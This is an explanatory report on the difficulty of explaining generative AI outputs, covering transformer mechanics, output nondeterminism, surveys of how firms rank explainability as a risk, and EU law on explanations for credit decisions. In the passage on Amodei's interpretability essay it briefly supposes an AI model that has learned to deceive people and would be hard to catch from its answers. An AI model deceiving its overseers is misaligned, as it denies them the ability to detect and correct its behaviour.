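# Explaining generative AI: why developers find it hard, what the methods can do, and what the law requires

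## What it means to explain the output of a generative model

Generative artificial intelligence systems produce text, images, sound or program code in response to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now use these models in work that affects other people, such as summarising medical notes or assessing loan applications. When a lender uses a model to help assess an application and refuses the loan, the applicant will want to know why, and in several places the law requires an answer. The model's developers often cannot give one, partly because of the way a model produces its output.

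### How a language model produces an answer

A language model calculates with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model replaces each token's number with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors using weights, also called parameters, which are numbers the model learned in training.

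Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design whose central step is attention. Attention lets the vector for one token take in information from the tokens before it, so that "payments" in "missed payments" ends up with different numbers from "payments" in "regular payments". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, write the step as

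Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three versions of the token vectors, each made by multiplying those vectors by a different table of learned weights, and d is the number of entries in a query vector. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for how relevant each token is to each other token. A model that generates text discards the scores for later tokens. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive shares that add up to one, and each token's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

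After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is" and the only candidates are "sunny" with a score of 2, "cloudy" with 1 and "mild" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Before applying softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "sunny" rises to 87 per cent, and at zero the program always picks the most likely token. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and they generate it token by token in the same way.

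The size of the calculation is hard to picture. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives unusually full figures for its V4-Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, and 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. It therefore uses weights nearly 15 trillion times to generate a 300-token answer, not counting the work of processing the question.

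Very little of this is in the program code. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete program that trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python. *microgpt demystifying llms*, a blogger's guide to the program, counts only 4,192 parameters in the model, but Karpathy says that everything a larger system adds is there for efficiency. A programmer could read all 200 lines and learn nothing about why the model favours one word over another, because the code would be the same for a model trained on recipes and a model trained on court judgments, and the difference between them would be in the weights.

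Developers do not write a model's weights by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training program runs the network on huge numbers of examples and, whenever the output is wrong, adjusts the strength of the connections to make it less wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." Training is also partly trial and error. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that two techniques stopped sudden failures in the model's training, but that why they work remains an open question.

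Anyone who has a generative model's weights can record every multiplication that produces an answer, so the usual name, "black box", is a little misleading. But turning that record into a reason that a person could check or act on takes a great deal of further work.

### The contrast with a credit scorecard

Lenders scored applicants long before language models existed, traditionally with a scorecard, which is a table of points. A simple invented scorecard might start everyone at 600, subtract 120 points for missed payments and 20 for a short time in the current job, and set the pass mark at 500. An applicant with both problems gets 460 and fails. Anyone with the table can explain why. The missed payments account for 120 of the 140 lost points, and without them the applicant would have scored 580 and passed. Each problem is a factor, a piece of the input that may have influenced the output.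 The explanation is complete because it is the same sum that the lender's computer did.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, distinguishes between simple and complex models. In a linear regression, which is similar to a scorecard, the formula shows how each input leads to the output. In a decision tree, a person can follow the if-then rules from top to bottom. In a deep neural network, the parameters interact in non-linear ways, so the effect of one input depends on the others. The paper concludes that nobody can conclusively attribute such a network's output to particular combinations of inputs.

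A language model processes the words about missed payments as a few tokens among hundreds, with no separate row for them. In each layer, attention mixes the vectors for those tokens with the rest of the application. The weights involved are also used to translate French or fix code. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so printing out the calculation would not help much.

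### What generative models add to the difficulty

Much of this is true of any large neural network, including one that only sorts photographs. Generative models add further difficulties, the first of which is the output itself. A scorecard returns one number, whereas a model with a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-120b's has about 40 billion possible answers only two tokens long, and a real answer may run to pages. Explaining that answer can involve many questions, such as why the model recommended refusal, why it mentioned income and why the text sounded so certain. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the text with. A review by Singapore's financial regulator, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, found this to be a problem for banks that put general-purpose models to new uses.

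The same question can get different answers because the output depends on a random draw. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove the randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". He traced the differences to the servers, which process requests in batches whose size varies with how busy they are. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which token the model chooses. With software that keeps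 the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a speed test on a smaller model the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Whoever runs the servers can therefore remove this obstacle by accepting slower output, but a lender that rents access to someone else's servers may be unable to reproduce the text on which it based a decision.

The wording of an input can also affect a language model's output. A scorecard has a box for missed payments that is either ticked or empty, however the applicant describes what happened. For a language model, "I missed two payments" and "two of my payments came in late" are different strings of tokens and lead to different calculations. The results may agree, but this is not guaranteed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent answers to identical or similar inputs among the known weaknesses of current systems.

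Explaining why a model behaves as it does may also require going back to its training data, and outsiders rarely know what that data was. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens but describes them only by broad categories, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. An outsider could not learn from this whether they included old lending decisions. Most other companies disclose no more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score of the companies it graded fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Some of that fall may come from stricter marking. The project's public summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the team raised the bar for several of its 100 indicators and graded some companies for the first time.

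Finally, most firms that use a leading model do not have its weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private and let customers send text and receive replies through an interface. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that firms seldom have the money or computing power to build their own large language model, and that vendors may decline, for commercial reasons, to explain how theirs works or how they trained it. A firm that has access only through an interface can vary the input and observe the output, but cannot examine the model's internals. Having the weights makes more kinds of analysis possible, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that the future behaviour of open models is also hard to assess.

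### Explanation, interpretability, transparency

"Explanation", "explainability" and "interpretability" have different meanings, though people use them interchangeably. An explanation is an account, for a particular audience, of why a system gave a particular output or how it works in general. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give such accounts for a system. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the model's internal workings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that an interpretable model is always explainable, while a model that nobody can interpret may still be explained from outside, through its behaviour. They treat both as matters of degree, so a supervisor asked whether a model has either property may answer "yes, to a certain extent". The vocabulary is not settled, and the US standards agency NIST attaches "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability,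 the reverse of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' usage.

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its data, tests and limits, which is different from explaining its outputs. DeepSeek is fairly transparent about the architecture of V4, but this doesn't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Conversely, a lender could give each applicant an accurate reason for a decision without publishing anything about its system.

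The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble in practice. A faithful explanation names what caused the output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a plausible explanation as one that its audience finds logical and coherent. Such an explanation may or may not be faithful. Suppose a letter refusing a loan blames the applicant's low income. Most readers would accept that, since lenders care about income. But if the model would have returned the same result at twice the income, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. Language models make this problem worse because they are best at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text, and a persuasive explanation can hide that the output relied on an accidental pattern in the data.

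Anyone can check a scorecard's letter against its table, but a language model has no such table, so researchers have to judge faithfulness by indirect signs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from one task or model to another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents one of the more practical tests, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Someone who has read the letter about low income, for example, should be able to predict what happens when the income goes up. Such predictions are one of the things people want explanations for, but the test does not quite match the definition of faithfulness, since an explanation could pass by naming something that only tends to accompany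 the true cause.

### Who needs an explanation

An explanation that suits one reader may be useless to another, and four kinds of reader matter most. Developers, who build models or systems that use them, want to find and fix faults. They need technical detail and usually an account of how the model behaves across many cases, because a single odd answer is little help in locating a fault.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank. Its staff have to decide when to rely on the output and when to overrule it, and its managers are accountable for the results. Both need to know what tends to influence the model's outputs and where it goes wrong, in terms that a credit officer without a computing degree can use.

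The affected person is the subject of a decision made with the system's help. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model. The patient never uses the system but can still suffer from its mistakes. A loan applicant is in a similar position. Most applicants want to know what counted against them and whether they could change it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest giving lay readers statements such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

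A regulator has to establish whether the firm follows the rules, including those against discrimination, and cannot do that from one applicant's letter. Regulators look for patterns across thousands of decisions, and for documents and test results they can check independently. An explanation with that much detail would overwhelm an applicant.

### The loan example

An invented example illustrates these needs. A lender uses a language model to assess personal loan applications. The model takes the text of an application and returns a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses any application that scores above 0.50. One applicant has missed payments on an earlier debt and recently started a new job. The application scores 0.80, so the lender refuses the loan.

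The lender can also run the model on copies of the application with one or both of these factors removed and everything else unchanged. For simplicity, we assume that the same text always gets the same score.

| Missed payments | Short time in the job | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 0.60 | Refused |
| No | Yes | 0.35 | Granted |
| No | No | 0.30 | Granted |

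## How highly developers and firms rank explainability as a risk

Most of the figures behind the common claim that developers rank explainability among their top risks come from surveys of executives whose firms use AI. In the fullest of those surveys, explainability ranks in the middle. Far fewer surveys have asked people who build models, who would probably answer differently from managers at a deployer such as the lender in the example.

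### What business leaders report

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 survey on the state of AI by the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* reports that 40 per cent of respondents identified explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, while 17 per cent said they were working to mitigate it. The 40 per cent figure doesn't show where explainability ranked, because when respondents can select several risks, many others may be selected more often.

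Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, gives a full list of risks from a separate survey of business leaders. The AI Index ran this survey with McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, in several regions but not in China. In 2024, 40 per cent considered explainability a relevant risk, the same share as in McKinsey's other survey, and 26 per cent were actively mitigating it. In 2025 the shares were 36 and 23 per cent, which put explainability eighth of fifteen risks, just above fairness.

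| Risk (2025) | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

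The fall from 40 to 36 per cent may be due to chance. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest round covered about 500 organisations, questioned between December 2025 and January 2026. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Explainability also fell from seventh to eighth place, but only because the 2025 questionnaire added autonomous or unintended actions as an option, and more respondents chose that than explainability.

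For every 100 organisations that called explainability relevant, about 64 were doing something about it, the lowest ratio among the eight leading risks. For inaccuracy the figure was 96. By the AI Index's figures, the gap between the share of organisations that called a risk relevant and the share acting on it was 13 points for explainability. Only autonomous actions had a wider gap, at 15 points. The gap was 11 points for intellectual property and 10 for privacy, although McKinsey singles out those two as the areas where action lags most.

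The respondents all had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They should know their firm's policy, but they did not need to have built a model to qualify. "Relevant" is also a weak word, because a risk manager could reasonably tick it for a risk that nobody at the firm has ever worried about.

### Problems firms have already had

Explainability ranks much higher when firms report on problems they have already had. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025, and asked the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI about risk. Of these, 51 per cent said their organisation had seen at least one negative consequence. Inaccuracy was the most common, reported by nearly a third, and explainability came second. But explainability was not among the risks that firms most often worked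 to mitigate.

This is the best evidence that explainability belongs near the top of the list of risks, at least for firms that use AI. But it is hard to know what respondents meant by a consequence of poor explainability, which is less easy to identify than an inaccurate answer. It might be a customer who asked why and got no answer, a project that the compliance department stopped, or an error that took weeks to trace.

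The risk categories also overlap. Suppose the lender discovers that its model has been refusing people for a reason unrelated to whether they repay. A manager filling in the questionnaire could fairly put this under inaccuracy, fairness, regulatory compliance or explainability. Much of the harm from opacity is probably counted in other rows of the table, because people notice the wrong decision first and find that the explanation is missing only when they investigate.

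The surveys also seem to show different trends. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents whose firms were working on explainability had grown since 2022, whereas in the AI Index it fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. Both may be right, as they cover different periods and respondents. Firms have become more active on AI risks in general, with the average respondent reporting efforts to manage two risks in 2022 and four in 2025.

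A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported answers to the question about mitigation from a new sample of 1,719 people, surveyed in May and June 2026. The list of risks still included explainability. "High performers", the 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and a significant benefit, were working on more risks than everyone else. The text highlights differences in preventing unauthorised actions and the exploitation of technical vulnerabilities, but does not mention explainability.

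Of the 1,490 respondents to the same McKinsey survey who used AI in their own work and described its effects, 1,078 were senior managers or above, including 654 at the very top of their organisations. Only 195 were individual contributors, the category that would include most working engineers, so it would be wrong to quote McKinsey's figures as the views of developers.

### What experts fear and what companies disclose

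Specialists in AI risk do not rank opacity near the top of the dangers AI poses to society. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and may revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "lack of transparency or interpretability", which they defined as difficulty in understanding or explaining how AI systems reach decisions, with results that include mistrust, trouble in enforcing standards, and errors that nobody can find and correct.

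Sixty per cent of the experts on the panel claimed expertise in opacity, more than for any other risk on the list. Even so, they did not rank it among the five most severe risks for the next five years, a group that included dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and false information. When each expert chose three top concerns, opacity was not among the five most common answers either. The risks tied for fifth place were each chosen by 21.6 per cent of the experts, so at most about one in five chose opacity.

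The severity ratings may be closer than the ranking suggests. The top five risks all averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so a risk outside the group could have scored nearly as high. The scale also puts opacity at a disadvantage because it measures deaths, financial losses, damage to rights and similar harms. A model that nobody can explain causes few of these directly, but it makes their causes harder to notice and fix. The panel was also not mainly developers, as only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company.

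A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined which risks companies acknowledge in public. It used 539 documents from 200 large listed companies, made up of the 100 largest in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model helped to sort the passages, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised in any of these documents that the risk existed or mattered, whether or not it described a response.

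Of the 100 largest companies, 19 acknowledged a lack of transparency or interpretability as a risk. It was the sixth most acknowledged of the 24 risks, far behind discrimination, which 41 companies acknowledged. For the largest 1,000 companies, the estimate is about 7 per cent. These figures are lower than McKinsey's 36 or 40 per cent, but it is easier to tick a box in an anonymous survey than to get a sentence into an annual report, which lawyers have to approve.

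More surprisingly, a larger share of chemical and pharmaceutical companies in the top 100 acknowledged the risk (five of 11) than of companies in finance and insurance (five of 21) or the information sector (four of 18). The Delphi experts had judged finance and information extremely vulnerable to this risk, and the broad manufacturing sector that includes pharmaceuticals only moderately so. Drug companies may acknowledge it more often because they are used to justifying their methods to regulators, although banks are too. The numbers are also so small that two or three companies could change the pattern.

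### The people who build models

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose models. The Delphi panel rated such developers' responsibility for transparency and interpretability at an average of 4.7 out of 5, which counts as primary responsibility. But Saeri and colleagues report that only three of the 13 publicly acknowledged a lack of transparency or interpretability as a risk, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. Lack of transparency or interpretability tied for thirteenth place among the 24 risks.

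This evidence comes from company documents, which engineers seldom write. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Still, if developers do rank explainability among their top risks, the publicly traded ones rarely report this to their shareholders.

Surveys of individual developers tend to ask about something slightly different. One that IBM commissioned of about 1,000 US developers of AI for businesses, published in 2025, found that transparency and traceability of data were among the top challenges. This means knowing which data a system used and where it came from. A developer could trace every document that went into the lender's system and still not know why it refused the loan.

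Interviews reveal more about why developers want explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Where firms used explanation methods, the users were mainly machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and seldom the people the models affected. The interviews predate ChatGPT, but developers still want explanations for debugging. McKinsey lists it among their reasons, along with improving models. An engineer who does not know why a model gave a bad answer can train it to avoid that answer, but cannot be confident that the underlying fault is gone.

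Developers, then, often see explainability more as a tool they lack than as a risk. This may be one reason it ranks low among risks. When asked about risk, a developer who spends all day trying to work out why a model misbehaves may name the misbehaviour rather than the difficulty of explaining it.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) is the clearest statement from a leading laboratory of the need for explainability. In the essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that AI companies do not understand how their own creations work, and calls this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The essay is mainly about safety. Without a way to look inside a model, developers cannot easily predict or rule out harmful behaviour, and a model that had learned to deceive people would be especially hard to catch from its answers alone.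 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able, by 2027, to reliably detect most problems in a model by examining its internals.

Developers also have a commercial reason to work on explainability. Amodei points out that opacity can keep AI out of work where the law requires explainable decisions, such as mortgage assessment. A developer that could open up such markets would have an advantage over its competitors, and McKinsey describes spending on explainability by laboratories like Anthropic as a bet on gaining one. Amodei's essay shows that the head of one major developer considers the problem urgent and has a business interest in solving it, but it cannot establish how the rest of the industry would rank it. The essay is also about interpretability, and progress there would not automatically give a lender a reason to put in a refusal letter.

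### Why firms do less than their concern suggests

Some of the gap between concern and action is not specific to explainability. For each of the fifteen risks in the survey behind the AI Index figures, more firms considered the risk relevant than were mitigating it. When asked what held back responsible AI measures in general, 59 per cent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48 per cent named budgets or other resources, and 41 per cent named uncertainty about regulation. Technical limitations came next at 38 per cent, up from 32 per cent a year earlier.

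All four plausibly affect explainability more than, say, cybersecurity. Most large firms already have a security department whose budget and routines they can extend to AI, but explainability usually requires new people. McKinsey advises firms to hire or train specialists, involve them from the start of each project, and pay for extra computing power during development and use. A firm that can access its model only through a vendor's interface may be unable to do much of this, even if it has the money. Legal uncertainty is another reason to wait, because a firm that does not know what kind of explanation a court or regulator will accept may spend heavily on the wrong one.

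Firms that spend money on explainability also have trouble telling whether it has achieved anything. Stanford HAI concludes that the standardised data needed to track progress over time in explainability, fairness and privacy do not exist. Inaccuracy is easier to track. One public leaderboard measures how often models insert false information when they summarise documents, and the 15 best models have rates of 1.8 to 5.4 per cent. A manager can use these rates to set a target, choose a model that meets it and check again next year.

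Model developers do not supply one either. The AI Index lists nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks and checks which of them the makers of leading models report. Most of the entries are blank, and none of the nine measures explainability. This gap exists because researchers have no agreed test for whether an explanation is faithful, even though six leading AI conferences accepted 405 papers on transparency and explainability in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. A firm comparing two products therefore has little to go on besides the vendors' assurances.

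Explanation methods are more common in firms under close supervision. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81 per cent of those using AI applied some kind of explanation method. That is several times the share of firms in McKinsey's surveys that were working on explainability. The surveys asked different questions, and a bank that runs a standard tool on one model counts towards the 81 per cent. But lenders and insurers have had to justify their models to supervisors for years, and many already had the staff and software to do so.

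Firms that had an explainability method did not necessarily understand their AI fully. In the same survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, while 34 per cent claimed a complete understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models and include language models, made up 17 per cent of the uses that firms reported. UK financial firms were therefore often explaining simpler models than the one in the loan example.

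## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

Many firms name uncertainty about regulation as an obstacle to responsible AI, and the law on explanations is scattered. Most of the rules impose one of two duties. A firm that makes a decision about someone may have to explain that decision to the person, and a developer may have to document its system for regulators, deployers and other developers. A lender that builds its own system can owe both, and has to meet them separately, because an explanation to an applicant gives the reasons for one refusal, while the documentation covers the system's design and test results.

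The rules below differ in what they require and in whether a firm may use the excuse that its model is too complex to explain. None of them gives an applicant a right to the model's weights or to an explanation of its internal computation.

### The GDPR and the disputed right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, places its main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the loan example, this is the lender. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people about certain automated decisions when it obtains their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for this information later, and the controller normally has a month to reply. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

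These duties apply at least to the decisions covered by Article 22, which a machine makes alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. The lender's rule of refusing every application that scores above 0.50 fits Article 22 closely. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

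That recital also mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but the binding articles do not use the word "explanation". Scholars disagreed for years about whether the right existed. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued that it did not. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights of their own, and the legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation into the binding text but left it out. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a firm obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. Since Article 15 uses the same words, Wachter and her co-authors concluded that it too covered only how a system works in general. They called this a right to be informed.

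Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can act on it, and that the GDPR makes clear what people should be able to do, including contest the decision. A loan applicant who knows only that the lender's model considers credit history and employment has nothing specific to contest. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) similarly finds an implicit right to explanation in the rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars also questioned how effective such a right would be in practice, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules.

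### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, because it had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand the result.

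According to the Vienna court that later referred the case, the information CK received showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to help determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have had to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

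The Court of Justice held, without adopting the list, that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A lender therefore could not satisfy an applicant's request by publishing its model's weights. But the court also held that complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the system used the data.

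The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. The lender in the example could tell the applicant that, without the missed payments, the score would have been 0.35 and the lender would have granted the loan. It could add that, with the missed payments but a longer time in the job, the score would have been 0.60 and the lender would still have refused. This is useful to the applicant and doesn't disclose the model's internals. The court left the decision to the national court, though, so a counterfactual may not be enough in every case.

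The words "actually applied" matter a great deal for language models because they seem to require a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible one. On this reading, a letter that wrongly gave low income as the reason for a refusal would not comply. The court's treatment of CK's two conflicting results supports this. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain how it had obtained the real one.

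The court held that the agency could not simply cite trade secrets and refuse to explain, but that it did not have to disclose everything to CK. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

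The judgment settled the main point in the scholars' dispute by reading Article 15(1)(h) as giving a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and its result in the individual case. The court's reasoning was close to Selbst and Powles's, since it held that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. It used recital 71 to interpret the article, as Wachter and her co-authors accepted a court could do, but reached the opposite conclusion to theirs. The ruling binds other national courts that face the same question.

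The older doubts about scope remain because the ruling covers only decisions within Article 22, so a firm can still argue that it doesn't apply because a person made the decision. Data protection laws outside the EU don't necessarily include a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the EU with India, whose data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and its processing, but not to an explanation of a decision.

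### Decisions that a person makes with a system's help

Article 22 still applies if the lender has a credit officer make the final decision but the officer merely signs what the model recommends. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The score in that case came from an outside agency, but a lender that always follows its own model's score is unlikely to be treated more leniently. If the officer weighs the evidence and sometimes overrules the model, Article 22 probably does not apply.

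The EU AI Act covers some of these decisions. Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

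Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. EU or national law can create further exceptions. The right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so a fully automated refusal still falls mainly under the GDPR.

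It is unclear how much the explanation must contain. On a narrow reading, the lender could say that the officer considered a refusal score of 0.80 and was concerned about the missed payments, without explaining why the model returned 0.80. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues more broadly that the explanation must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. That would be difficult without an explanation of the score. In an article, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc welcomes the right but expects it to have limited practical impact, because it covers only some high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

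It is also not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed many of the Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its own wording it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and without them it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers.

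Another amended provision, Article 111(2), also supports the later date. It exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Together, these provisions suggest that applicants cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, although a court might disagree. They also mean that a private lender with a system in use by then could stay outside the Act for years if it did not significantly change the design. That may be hard with a language model, since vendors retire old versions and a new one could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

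For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive may matter more than Article 86. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even when a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the GDPR is an important guide to what this explanation must contain because its wording is similar, but notes that not everyone agrees. If courts follow that approach, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* will also influence cases in which a loan officer made the final decision.

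### Documents for regulators, deployers and other developers

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, says regulation is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. The Act mainly requires developers, which it calls providers, to record how they built and tested a high-risk system and to give deployers enough information to use it properly. It does not ban lenders from using systems whose decisions cannot be explained. Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks.

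| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who receives the result | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators and approved inspection bodies | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Whoever monitors or investigates the system | Automatic logs of events | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Instructions and help in interpreting outputs | 2 December 2027 |
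| Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Staff who oversee the system | Means to understand, overrule and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | EU and national authorities, developers who build on the model, and the public | Model documentation, guidance on limits, and a summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |

The December 2027 date applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Much of the earlier literature gives 2 August 2026 for credit scoring, which was correct until the amendment. The European Parliament and the Council said in the amending regulation that they postponed the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities.

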